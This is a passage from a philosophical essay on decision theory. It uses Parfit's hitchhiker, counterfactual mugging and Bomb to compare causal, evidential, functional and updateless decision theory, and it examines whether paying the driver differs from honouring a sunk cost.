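When less is at stake, the driver has to be more accurate for paying to be worthwhile. If the traveller would only have had an uncomfortable night in the desert, as bad as losing $1,500, then *C*/*B* is 2/3 and the driver has to be right more than three times in four.

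### How functional decision theory reaches payment

Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends the same act for a different reason. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anything computes or predicts that output. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this with two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly and someone enters 6288 + 1048 into each, both will display 7336. Neither calculator affects the other, but they agree because they compute the same function. When two events both depend on the output of the same procedure in this way, the relation between them is called subjunctive dependence.

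Subjunctive dependence differs from correlation. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, choosing a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe who copies down the Paris calculator's output, for example, would have written something different if that output had been different.

The contrast with CDT is clearest in the formulas. Under CDT, an agent who has observed *x* chooses the act *a* that maximises

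E(*V* | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*),

where *V* is the value of the outcome and "do" means changing the act, along with everything the act causes, while leaving the rest of the world alone. Under FDT, the agent maximises

E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)).

Here *P* stands for the agent's beliefs and *G* for a graph of what depends on what. The agent imagines a change in what its procedure outputs when given *x*, along with everything that depends on that output. In the CDT formula, the observation is a fact the agent holds fixed, but in the FDT formula it only identifies which output the agent is choosing.

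At the cash machine, a traveller who follows FDT therefore compares two possible outputs of the procedure he is running. If it outputs "pay", the driver probably foresaw this and took him to town, which gives an expected value of $989,010. If it outputs "refuse", she probably foresaw that and left him in the desert, which gives an expected value of $10,000, so he pays. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that this involves no belief in backward causation. The traveller doesn't think his payment sends a signal to the driver's past self, any more than one calculator sends a signal to the other.

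The driver's judgement depends on the traveller's decision procedure, even though she has no model of his mind and can only tell whether he is lying. The traveller is clever enough to work out in the desert what he will decide in town, and he does so by going through the same reasoning he will use there. She reads the result in his face. If that reasoning led to a different conclusion, he would have to make a different admission at the roadside.

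An agent who follows FDT also leaves the $1,000 behind in the problem of the transparent boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Drescher (2006). Meacham finds a version of it in earlier work by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who used it to show that followers of EDT can end up just as poor as followers of CDT. Suppose the agent would take the $1,000 if the other box were empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a policy of leaving the $1,000 on seeing a full box is worth $990,010 and a policy of taking it is worth $11,000. Each figure is exactly $1,000 more than the corresponding one for the hitchhiker, as if the agent with the boxes had started with an extra $1,000. This supports the claim that leaving the $1,000 is the same decision as paying the driver.

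FDT has an unsolved problem that CDT lacks. A procedure's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so an agent that will pay has to imagine a mathematical falsehood to consider refusing. *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, the transcript of a talk, describes an agent that does not move left but still benefits from considering what would happen if it did. That kind of reasoning is ordinary, but it is much less familiar to reason about what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from mathematical falsehoods, and their formula works only if someone supplies the graph *G*. The graph is easy to supply in the hitchhiker case, because the story specifies what the driver's judgement depends on.

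FDT also chooses among policies in the form that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer. They use a simpler form because both forms give the same result in all the cases they discuss, including that of the traveller, who makes only one decision.

### The case for acting as though bound

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for leaving the $1,000 in the transparent box, all of which apply equally to paying the driver.

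One argument starts from the fact that followers of CDT and EDT would both bind themselves to pay if they could. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, the argument goes, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. An agent who can do this saves the cost of a binding device and doesn't need to foresee the problem. Parfit would answer that the binding causes the rescue, whereas the later payment causes nothing. The argument therefore works only if the behaviour is predictable, since a traveller who pays on a whim gains nothing from resembling someone who signed an order.

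Another argument is that EDT conflicts with the common view among economists that a fully rational agent should never expect free information to make him worse off, since he could always ignore it. Suppose a traveller loses consciousness at the roadside and must later decide, before opening his eyes, whether to authorise the payment if he turns out to be in town. Under EDT he authorises it, because paying would be good evidence that he is in town. If he opens his eyes first and sees the town, he refuses. A driver who can foresee this will take him only if he keeps his eyes shut, so in the desert he should be willing to pay up to $979,010 for a reliable blindfold.

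Meacham reports a baseball example from Arntzenius that shows the same weakness. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the gambler whether he will win it. Whichever he hears, EDT favours the Red Sox, because that bet pays more if he wins and loses less if he loses. He can therefore expect to lose $7 over the series. If he had bet on the Yankees every time without listening to the predictor, he could have expected to gain $7. A gambler who chose the best policy in advance would bet on the Yankees whatever he heard.

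This argument is strong against EDT but has no force against CDT. A follower of CDT refuses to pay even with his eyes shut, because authorising the payment can't cause his rescue, and he bets on the Yankees whatever the predictor tells him.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on the remaining argument, that agents who pay do better. Someone about to be stranded should hope that he follows FDT, and anyone who loves him should hope so too. Yudkowsky and Soares find it strange to think that the correct theory of rationality could be one that parents should hide from their children.

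The usual reply is that the driver rewards irrationality. One can always invent a case that rewards a silly theory, such as one where a predictor gives money only to people who choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it is unfair to reward or punish agents for how they make decisions. But the driver would take any traveller who was going to pay, whatever theory he used to reach that decision.

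Defenders of CDT also argue from dominance. The traveller never gains by paying, whether or not the driver takes him, and he loses $1,000 by paying if she does. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this comparison already assumes CDT, because it changes the traveller's act while holding the prediction of it fixed. If the prediction changes with the act, refusing no longer dominates. This answer is fair, but it applies to both sides. Payers do better by $979,010 among travellers in the desert, and refusers do better by $1,000 among travellers who have reached town. The argument that payers do better therefore depends on which travellers one thinks should be compared.

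They add that the correct theory should endorse its own use, which CDT doesn't do. A follower of CDT who expects to meet drivers like this one would change himself into someone who pays them if he could. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this and hold that rational agents can be inconsistent over time.

### What the driver's help has to depend on

Under UDT and FDT, the traveller has a reason to pay only if the driver's help depended on whether he would pay. They give him no reason to pay a driver who takes every stranded traveller to town, since she would have driven him even if he were going to refuse. He may still owe her the money if he promised it.

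By contrast, suppose again that the driver finds the traveller unconscious and takes him to town only because she judges that he would pay. If she is 99% accurate, the policy of paying is worth $989,010 and the policy of not paying is worth $10,000, as before, so UDT recommends paying her even though he has promised her nothing.

The argument therefore does not depend on the promise itself, although a promise may still affect the answer indirectly. Many people pay only what they have agreed to pay, and a driver who knows this will want an agreement before she predicts that a traveller will pay. A policy can also specify different acts in town depending on whether the traveller promised. If drivers help only those who they predict will keep a promise, the best policy may be to pay after promising and not otherwise. But in both cases the promise gives the traveller a reason to pay only because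 it is connected with the driver's prediction.

The driver's help also has to depend on what the traveller will do later, not only on what he intends now. Suppose a traveller sincerely means to pay because he has never thought about whether he will still have reason to once he is in town. If the driver can detect only sincerity, her decision to take him doesn't depend on what he would decide there. If she recognises a sincere traveller 99% of the time, paying is worth $989,010 to him and refusing is worth $990,000, so on arrival he has no reason to pay. A more thoughtful traveller meeting the same driver does have a reason. He can't sincerely say that he will pay unless he has worked out that he will, so her help does depend on what he decides in town.

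Whether the traveller has reason to pay depends on how much more likely the driver is to pick up a payer than a refuser, not on how often she is right. If 99 travellers in 100 pay anyway, a driver who picks up everyone will be right about 99% of them without telling payers from refusers. Under FDT, the driver's choice must also depend on what the traveller's decision procedure says about paying, rather than merely correlate with it. Suppose she picks up only people in walking boots, and they nearly always pay. The traveller would be wearing the same boots whatever his decision procedure said about paying, so under FDT he should keep his money.

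The traveller may not know what sort of driver he has met. Suppose that, even once he is in town, he can't tell drivers who help everyone from selective drivers, who judge with 99% accuracy. A policy of paying costs him $1,000 if the driver helps everyone and gains him an expected $979,010 if she is selective. Paying is therefore the better policy if more than about one driver in 980 is selective. A traveller who can tell them apart does best to pay only the selective ones.

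A puzzle about blackmail shows that policy choosers don't pay everyone who makes accurate predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a woman who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter asking for $1,000. He explains that he sent it only because either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will not pay. Under EDT she pays, because paying would prove that her house has no termites. But her decision affects only whether she receives the letter, not whether she has termites. If the chance of termites is 1%, a policy of paying costs her $10,990 on average, while refusing costs her $10,000. UDT and FDT recommend refusing. The driver, by contrast, provides a benefit that the traveller would not otherwise have had.

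### Paying for a benefit that never came

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case in which the person who pays gets nothing, unlike the traveller at the cash machine, who has had his ride. A perfectly honest and reliable predictor called Omega tells a man that it has tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks him for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given him $10,000, but only if it had predicted that he would hand over the $100 on tails. The man had not heard of the arrangement before the toss, and he will never meet Omega again.

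Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. After the toss, paying only costs the man $100. He couldn't have bound himself to pay beforehand, because he didn't know about the offer. Nor can he tell himself that a copy of him in a parallel world is enjoying the $10,000, since Nesov supposes that the coin lands tails in practically all of them.

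LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports that CDT and EDT both recommend refusing and UDT recommends paying. UDT treats the man and the traveller alike because it scores a policy by adding up its results in every situation that might have arisen, however the coin fell. The cases differ in that nobody whom Omega asks for money ever gets the $10,000, whereas everyone the driver asks has had the ride, if she never errs.

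Under Gauthier's 1994 test, an agent keeps to a course only if doing so leaves him better off than if he had never adopted it. The traveller should therefore pay, since he is far better off than if he had never been a payer, but the man asked to pay Omega should refuse, since paying would leave him $100 worse off. Someone who thinks the traveller should pay because he has gained from being a payer can thus accept Gauthier's test without accepting UDT. UDT requires an agent to pay even when the gain went to a version of himself that never existed, and many people who would willingly pay the driver will be reluctant to accept that.

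Gauthier's test and UDT agree about a symmetrical version of the case. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, and afterwards hands over $10,000 if it predicts that the man would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Someone who would pay on either result always ends up $9,900 ahead, while someone who would refuse on either result always gets nothing. CDT still recommends refusing, because paying the $100 doesn't cause Omega to hand over the $10,000. Both of the others recommend paying, because a man with a policy of paying is certain to end up better off than he would have been without it. So they disagree about Nesov's version because the coin toss leaves the payer worse off there, not because his payment causes no benefit.

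A comment on Nesov's post gives an everyday version of the original case. A company is selling the last two tickets in a lottery at $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Should you pay him when he asks for his $100 back? One reader said yes, because the ticket was worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. Others pointed out that you have a friendship with Bob to protect and may want him to do the same again. It is also unclear whether Bob would have withheld the winnings from someone he expected not to repay him. The example therefore shows that people will pay for a chance that came to nothing, but not that they would do so for the reason that applies in Omega's case.

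Another comment introduces No-mega, a predictor who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let *n* be the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. Paying is then worth (1 − *n*) × $4,950 and refusing is worth *n* × $10,000, so refusing is the better policy if *n* is more than about a third. An agent that chooses policies goes by how likely each meeting was beforehand, so No-mega still matters after the agent has met Omega. The traveller's prior beliefs matter in the same way. If benefactors roamed the desert looking for people who would cheat a driver, he might do better to be a cheat, but he has much more reason to expect drivers who want their petrol money.

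## How keeping the promise differs from honouring a sunk cost

Updateless decision theory recommends paying for a ride one has already had, so it still needs a defence against the charge that this is the sunk cost fallacy. Heath's (1995) version of the bygones principle covers the traveller's case because it treats past benefits, as well as past costs, as irrelevant.

Bass, in *Sunk Costs*, shows how strong the charge of honouring a sunk cost is, although he doubts that sunk costs should always be ignored. He borrows an example in which a couple have paid a non-refundable $100 deposit for a weekend at a resort. Halfway there, they both feel slightly ill and realise they would have a better time at home. Bass compares them with another couple on the same road with the same preferences, prospects and money, who never paid a deposit. That couple should plainly turn back. The couple who paid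 face the same options and outcomes, so they should turn back too.

Bass then makes the same comparison for promises. Suppose two people have the same preferences, assets and expectations, but only one has made a promise. If rational choice depends only on those three things, the promise makes no difference. Bass concludes that the argument against honouring sunk costs is also an argument against keeping a promise when doing so no longer benefits the person who made it, and he sees very little hope of distinguishing the two cases within the standard theory.

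Doody notes in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* that honouring sunk costs appears to violate separability, a condition that McClennen's resolute traveller also violates. A defender of paying therefore can't just reject separability, because that would equally excuse the couple who drive on to the resort. The defender has to explain why the past should count for the traveller but not for the couple.

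### The season-ticket experiment

The best-known evidence that people honour sunk costs is a study of theatre season tickets in Arkes and Blumer's *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). The seller charged the first 60 people who came to buy season tickets at Ohio University $15, $13 or $8, in an order randomised beforehand, and explained the discounts as a promotion. Arkes and Blumer left out six people who were buying as couples, since they would decide together whether to go. That left 18 people who paid full price, 19 with the $2 discount and 17 with the $7 discount. The ticket stubs were in different colours, so the researchers could count how many tickets each group used.

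Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those with the small discount and 3.29 for those with the large one. Over the last five plays the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, and the differences were not statistically significant.

Because the prices were random, the three groups should have expected to enjoy the plays equally. The money was gone whether they went or not. Arkes and Blumer infer that paying more made people go more often, and suggest that this is because people don't want to appear wasteful.

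This is fairly weak evidence for such a well-known result. The difference early in the season was less than one ticket per person and was significant only on one-tailed tests, which measure evidence for an effect in one direction. The price had no significant effect over the whole season.

Arkes and Blumer got a much larger effect from questionnaires. They asked students to imagine running an airline that was developing a plane that radar couldn't detect, when another firm had just started selling a better one. If the airline had already spent 90% of its $10 million research budget on the plane, 41 of 48 students said they would spend the rest to finish it. If it had spent nothing on the plane, only 10 of 60 said they would spend the last $1 million of the budget to build it.

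### Judging a project as a policy

A policy chooser doesn't approve of finishing bad projects, even though he is willing to do things that will do him more harm than good from then on.

Suppose a project has cost 80 so far and would cost another 30 to finish. The finished product will be worth 300 or 20, with equal probability, and the owner learns which before deciding whether to finish.

| Policy | If the product is worth 300 | If it is worth 20 | Average |
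|---|---|---|---|
| Always finish | 190 | −90 | 50 |
| Finish only if worthwhile | 190 | −80 | 55 |
| Never finish | −80 | −80 | −80 |

The top two policies differ only when the product is worth 20. Finishing then means spending 30 to get 20, which loses 10. This happens half the time, so always finishing is worse by 5 on average. The size of the sunk cost doesn't affect this comparison, because both policies include the same past spending. The difference would still be 5 if the owner had spent 8 or 120 instead of 80.

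People also make the opposite mistake. Heath's experiments, which Doody discusses, suggest that people abandon a project when its total cost will exceed its value, even if finishing it would reduce their loss. Suppose a project has already cost 80 and will cost another 30 to finish, and the product is equally likely to be worth 300 or 100. An owner who always finishes averages a profit of 90, but one who finishes only if the whole project makes a profit averages 55. When the product is worth 100, he gives up 70 because the total cost would be 110.

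Finishing a product worth 20 loses 10 when the time comes, and a policy of finishing it is also worse beforehand, so honouring the sunk cost is a mistake both ex post and ex ante. Paying the driver loses $1,000 when the time comes, so it looks like a mistake ex post, but beforehand a policy of paying is worth $979,010 more than a policy of refusing.

### What the earlier event depended on

This difference arises because the owner would have spent the 80 whatever he did later, but the driver would probably have left the traveller behind if the traveller had been going to break his promise.

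We can write this as a test. Suppose an agent is in a situation where something has already happened that is worth *V* to him, and performing some further act would cost him *C*. Let *a* be the chance that he would reach this situation if his policy were to perform the act, and *b* the chance if his policy were not to. Performing is then worth *a*(*V* − *C*) and not performing is worth *bV*, so performing is the better policy when

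(*a* − *b*)*V* > *aC*.

For the traveller, *V* is the $1,000,000 that the rescue is worth to him, *C* is the fare, *a* is 0.99 and *b* is 0.01. The left side is $980,000 and the right side is $990, so he should pay. For the owner whose product turns out to be worth only 20, *V* is −80 and *C* is the 10 he would lose by finishing. He had an even chance of getting into this situation under either policy, so *a* and *b* are both 0.5. The left side is 0 and the right side is 5, so he should stop.

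A policy chooser nearly always follows the bygones principle. If what he would do in one situation affects neither his chance of getting into it nor what happens to him in any other, he can find the best policy by choosing the best act for each situation separately. The theatre takes the $15 and the resort takes the $100 whatever the customers do later, so UDT, like CDT, recommends staying home from a dull play and turning back from the resort.

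Bass may be right that the standard theory can't separate the two cases, because it compares people only from the moment of choice onwards. The traveller and a man who never needed a ride face the same future at the cash machine. But if the traveller had been going to refuse to pay, he probably wouldn't be there, while the other man would be there anyway. An act theorist will say that this doesn't matter now. This is the earlier disagreement about whether to choose acts or policies, and siding with the policy chooser doesn't commit anyone to honouring sunk costs.

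A version of the project passes the test. Suppose the 80 comes from an investor who wants the product to exist even if it is worth only 20 to the owner. She pays only if she judges that he will finish it whatever he learns, and she is right 99% of the time. If she pays, always finishing is worth 130 to him and finishing only if worthwhile is worth 135. But she is 99% likely to pay if his policy is always to finish, and only 1% likely otherwise, so the expected values of the two policies are 128.7 and 1.35. He should therefore finish even a product worth 20. He would be keeping to the policy that got him the money, though an observer might accuse him of honouring a sunk cost.

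A careful owner considers what he will do later before he starts, so his spending can also seem to depend on a prediction. If starting costs 80, he would start whether his policy is to stop when the product turns out badly or always to finish, because the project is worthwhile either way. If starting costs 132, the project is worth 3 under the first policy and −2 under the second, so he starts only if he expects to ignore the sunk cost. The earlier spending then does depend on the later choice, but in a way that counts against finishing.

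In *Sunk Costs*, a blog post with a discussion below it, Brian Weatherson (2004) distinguished choosing a course of action and sticking to it from appealing to sunk costs later. He thought many philosophers who reject act choice recommend sticking to a course, but few recommend honouring sunk costs. The philosopher Matt Weiner wondered whether many arguments for leaving the $1,000 in a predictor's box would also support the sunk cost fallacy. They don't if they rest on the fact that the predictor would have filled the other box only for someone who was going to leave the $1,000. But Weatherson's distinction is not enough by itself, because "always finish" is also a course that someone can choose at the start and stick to.

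### The driver's cost and the traveller's benefit

In the hitchhiker case, the sunk cost belongs to the driver, who has spent $100 on the trip.

Suppose the traveller admits halfway to town, when the driver has spent $50, that he won't pay. Going on would cost her another $50 and bring her nothing. If she cares only about the money and drives on because she has already come so far, she commits the fallacy of honouring a sunk cost.

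The driver's expense does not by itself give the traveller a policy reason to pay. Suppose she was going to town anyway and had a spare seat, so the ride cost her nothing, but she took only people she expected to pay. A policy of paying would still be worth $989,010 to him. If the ride had cost her $900 but she took everyone, he would have no policy reason to pay her.

His own benefit isn't a reason in itself either. The test multiplies the size of the benefit by the difference his policy made to his chance of getting it. If that difference is zero, even a benefit of $1,000,000 gives him no policy reason to pay.

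The same test gives mixed results for Bass's own examples of promises. In one, a man has promised to take in his neighbour's post but falls ill, and doing it is now exactly as good for him as not doing it. His neighbour gave him nothing in exchange for the promise, so UDT adds no reason to fetch the post. Bass also mentions a deathbed promise that nobody else knows about. The promiser has a policy reason to keep it if the dying woman left him her house because she judged that he would keep his word. If she would have left him the house anyway, his reason has to be moral.

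### Using sunk costs against temptation

Some philosophers and economists defend honouring sunk costs in particular circumstances. Robert Nozick argued in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) that the tendency to do so can help people resist temptation. Prindle Institute (2022) gives the example of someone who wants on Friday to make sure that he will go to a concert on Saturday. If he knows that he honours sunk costs, he can do this by buying the ticket in advance.

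Suppose that on Friday he values the concert at $70 and an evening at home at $20, and the ticket costs $40. Going would leave him $30 ahead, which is better than staying at home. But on Saturday he will be tired, and for a few hours an evening at home will seem worth $80. If he can ignore the $40 he has spent, he will stay at home. If he hates to waste it, he will go, and by his Friday judgement he will have gained $10 from the habit.

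This is a reason for having the tendency, so it is a kind of policy reason. But the $40 has only a psychological role. If his Friday judgement is right, he should go to the concert even if someone gave him the ticket. He should also go according to Bratman's regret test, provided he will be sorry on Sunday if he doesn't. And the habit is crude, because he may follow it even when he has the flu, whereas a better policy would make an exception for illness.

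According to Doody, Steele criticised Nozick's argument largely because it gives a reason to have the tendency to honour sunk costs, but not a reason for the acts the tendency produces. Parfit would likewise say that a drug's usefulness is a reason to take it, but not a reason for the acts it causes. Nozick's argument doesn't help the traveller either, because his wish to keep $1,000 isn't a temptation that will pass.

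A known tendency to honour sunk costs can also persuade other people. The Prindle Institute describes someone who convinces a doubtful friend that he will go to a concert by showing her his ticket. Suppose she will drive an hour to fetch him only if she thinks he will go. If she makes the trip and he would then rather stay at home, he has a policy reason to go, because she would not have made the trip if he had been going to back out. He has this reason because her help depended on his going, not because he paid for the ticket. He would have the same reason if the ticket had been free and his expression had convinced her instead.

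Weatherson is unimpressed by this kind of advantage. He compares it to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Throwing the steering wheel out of the window can win the game, but it is a terrible move if circumstances change. This is a good objection to a general habit of honouring sunk costs. It has less force against UDT, because a UDT agent can adopt a policy of following through only where someone's help depended on its doing so.

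### Reputation, information and tight budgets

Economists have defended honouring sunk costs on grounds that act theorists can accept. In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue that it is often rational to react to past spending because it carries information, affects one's reputation or limits the money and time one has left.

The budget case is the simplest. Suppose an owner has spent 80 on a project and has 30 left, and a better project would cost 60 to start. He can't afford the better project, so he may do best to finish the present one. The 80 matters only because he no longer has it. Spending money might limit a promiser's choices in the same way, but that has nothing to do with his having promised.

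Past spending can be informative when people forget why they started a project. Baliga and Ely, in *Mnemonomics*, present a theory in which honouring sunk costs is the best response to limited memory. Suppose a manager finds an old file showing that she spent 80 on a project, but she can't remember the forecasts. She wouldn't have spent so much without expecting a good return, so the 80 is evidence that the project is worth finishing. If she had spent only 8, that would be weaker evidence.

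In the example with the table, the owner already knows whether the product is worth 300 or 20, so he learns nothing more from the 80. Similarly, someone who has forgotten why he made a promise might take the promise as evidence that keeping it is worthwhile, but the traveller remembers why he made his and knows that paying will bring him nothing further.

Abandoning projects can damage a person's reputation, just as breaking promises can. A manager who keeps doing it may find it hard to recruit people for the next project. An agent using CDT can take this future loss into account, but the hitchhiker case is set up so that there is none.

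### Redeeming past sacrifices

Thomas Kelly's *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004) defends honouring sunk costs without relying on limited memory, reputation or weak will. Its main idea, as Weatherson summarises it, is that a present action can be justified because it redeems a past one. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes a passage in which Kelly considers someone who prefers that any great sacrifices others have made for a valuable goal not be in vain.

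Suppose a colleague ruined her health working on the project in the table, and its owner would value completing her work at 15. Finishing the product, which is worth 20, would then gain him 5 instead of losing him 10, so CDT and UDT both recommend finishing it. He can do so without rejecting the bygones principle, since he can still affect whether her work led to anything.

Weatherson finds the idea interesting but thinks it needs a fuller account of which past actions are worth redeeming. His example is the Boston Red Sox, who kept playing Tony Clark long after he had shown he wouldn't justify his $5,000,000 salary. Few people would say that sending Clark out to bat again redeemed the decision to hire him.

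Kelly's reason for honouring a sunk cost could also apply to keeping a promise. The driver went to some trouble to be paid, and the traveller may want her trouble not to have been in vain. If so, he has a reason to pay. But the dollar figures already include that reason, and by stipulation he still does better if he refuses.

Kelly's reason to redeem a sacrifice also applies in different cases from the policy reason. Suppose one driver loses a day's wages to rescue the traveller, hoping for payment but willing to take him even if he won't pay. Kelly's reason to pay is strong here because the driver made a sacrifice, but there is no policy reason to pay, because she would have taken him anyway. Now suppose another driver has a spare seat and loses nothing by taking him, but takes only people who will pay. The traveller has a policy reason to pay her, but there is hardly any sacrifice to redeem.

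Bass makes a similar proposal about a composer who has written part of a symphony. If she finishes it, the opening chords she wrote six weeks ago become the beginning of a complete work, and she may reasonably think that this makes her earlier effort more valuable. He suggests that friendships and careers can have the same structure. Kauppinen, in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, agrees with economists that it is irrational to care about sunk costs, but argues that a past investment isn't sunk if one can still change what it contributes to one's excellence as an agent who pursues goals over time.

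A traveller who thinks this way might see the promise and the payment as parts of one honest transaction, which he would spoil by refusing. He would then value completing the transaction, and the figures would already include that value. Valuing this would also give him a reason to keep promises that brought him nothing, such as the one about the neighbour's post, so the reason doesn't depend on choosing policies in advance.

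### The story one can tell

Doody's defence is about how people appear to others and to themselves. He notes that people don't always feel pressure to honour sunk costs. Someone who pays $100 for an opera ticket and later doesn't feel like going may think he ought to go anyway. But if a clerk had accidentally given him the ticket instead of a $100 note when he asked for change, he would happily stay at home, although he would have lost the same amount. And someone who rents an expensive raincoat for a camping trip feels no pressure to wear it when the sun shines.

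Doody explains this with what he calls diachronic misfortune, which people suffer when they end up with an outcome they like less than one they could have reached by choosing differently. The man who stays at home has clearly wasted $100, but if he goes to the opera, others may think he wanted to go all along. The camper can't hide his misfortune by wearing the raincoat, because everyone can see that it isn't raining. The man with the accidental ticket made no choice about the opera that he needs to defend.

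Doody argues that it is reasonable to want to hide such misfortunes. People look for partners who are predictable and successful, so someone who visibly changes his mind or loses bets may seem a poor choice. Doody thinks people have therefore come to want a flattering story about themselves for its own sake, much as they like sweet things that contain no sugar.

His account of how people came to have this desire resembles an argument for a policy. He suggests that if ideally rational people kept up appearances only when they thought others were watching, they would sometimes guess wrong and would find one another harder to predict. They might therefore cooperate less successfully than people who always cared about their story. But he claims that going to the opera is reasonable because the person has this desire, not because the desire is useful. The desire is therefore a preference, which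 an agent who chooses acts rather than policies can count in the usual way.

The desire to hide a misfortune gives the traveller no reason to pay, because he has not suffered one. If he refuses, he has his life and his $1,000, which is the best of the three outcomes. The figures also include any wish he has to seem trustworthy, even to himself, which Doody's wider account of why people want to look like good partners would help to explain.

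Doody also accepts that he hasn't shown it is rational to honour a sunk cost merely because one has spent the money, though he doubts that anybody does this. And he agrees with the business textbooks that honouring sunk costs is irrational for someone who wants only to make as much money as possible. The policy argument for paying the driver, however, applies even to a traveller who cares only about his life and his money.

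### Incomplete preferences

Sometimes a person can't rank two options. According to a summary by the business school IESE, *Choices without preferences*, a paper by Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie, suggests that such people aren't necessarily irrational. They tend to stick to a choice once they have made it, and the paper argues that they do so for rational reasons, such as staying consistent and replacing uncertainty with stability.

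An invented example shows how sticking to a choice could help. A student can't say whether she would rather be a doctor or a lawyer, and she picks medicine. After a year she switches to law, which seems no worse. A year later she switches back to medicine, which again seems no worse than law, but she has now lost two years. She has ended up with something she likes less than what she started with, although neither switch seemed bad at the time. A policy of sticking to her first choice would have prevented this.

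That is a policy reason to continue, and she would have had the same reason the day after she made her choice. The year she has since spent therefore doesn't justify staying, though an observer may think she is honouring it. Her reason also doesn't require anyone's earlier help to have depended on what she would do.

The argument doesn't give the traveller a reason to pay, because he can rank his options and prefers to keep the $1,000. It could apply to a promise whose cost is harder to judge. Suppose he had promised the driver a week's work on her roof and, once in town, couldn't say whether he would rather do that or spend the week with his parents. He would then have a reason to stick to what he had already chosen, even if she would have driven him to town without the promise.

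## Objections to policy choice and the replies, 2015 to 2026

Much recent criticism of UDT and FDT starts from the fact that both theories can advise an agent to accept a loss it foresees. A traveller who pays the driver $1,000 because the driver's help depended on his paying isn't honouring a sunk cost, but he knows that he will get nothing new for the money.

### The known loss

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) turns this objection into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what state the world is in and what each option would bring should take the option that brings the most. Expected utility is a way of dealing with uncertainty, so he thinks it isn't needed when there is none. The traveller in town has this certainty, yet UDT and FDT recommend the worse option.

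Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, makes a similar complaint in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), using an example of blackmail. A man has done something that would ruin him if it came out, and a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 to keep quiet. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and the man will never be in such a situation again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz thinks the man would be insane not to pay, because he is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

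A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that FDT recommends paying if the demand is small enough and the blackmailer mistakenly approaches enough of the people who would refuse. Suppose the demand is $1, ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer approaches everyone who would pay. Refusing is then the better policy only if he approaches fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse. If he approaches one in a hundred of them, refusing costs $10,000 on average and paying costs $1, so FDT recommends paying. Schwarz answered that the objection still holds if the blackmailer is reliable enough. He is right, although no human blackmailer is likely to be that reliable.

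The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, describes a case closer to the hitchhiker's. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes a man only if she predicts that, thirty years later, he will painfully cut off his own leg for no benefit. Suppose never waking is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and losing the leg is as bad as losing $400,000. Compared with never waking, the policy of cutting off the leg is then worth $599,400, and the policy of keeping it is worth $1,000. But thirty years later the man is certainly awake, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be crazy for him to harm himself to raise the probability of something that has already happened.

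Anyone who thinks the traveller should pay for purely instrumental reasons has to accept the same conclusion about the leg or find a relevant difference between the cases. The size of the loss isn't a relevant difference, because waking is still worth more than the leg. An obvious difference is that the traveller repays someone who helped him, whereas nobody gains from the amputation. If this is why the two cases feel different, the feeling that the traveller should pay is probably moral rather than instrumental.

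Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement about such cases from neutral premises.

### Bomb

In MacAskill's own example, Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. The right one is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put a bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note explaining that she had predicted "right". The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

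FDT recommends taking the left box, even when the bomb is visible. The predictor almost always foresees this choice and leaves the bomb out, so if burning to death is as bad as losing $1 billion, the policy costs less than a trillionth of a cent on average. A policy of taking the right box costs almost exactly $100. CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100, because the agent can see the bomb.

Abram Demski, who defends UDT, replied in a comment on MacAskill's post that, as the case is described, an agent who would take the left box would almost never face this situation. He compares the agent who sees the bomb to a gambler who has just lost a good bet, with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) also defends FDT against MacAskill, on the ground that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision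 procedure.

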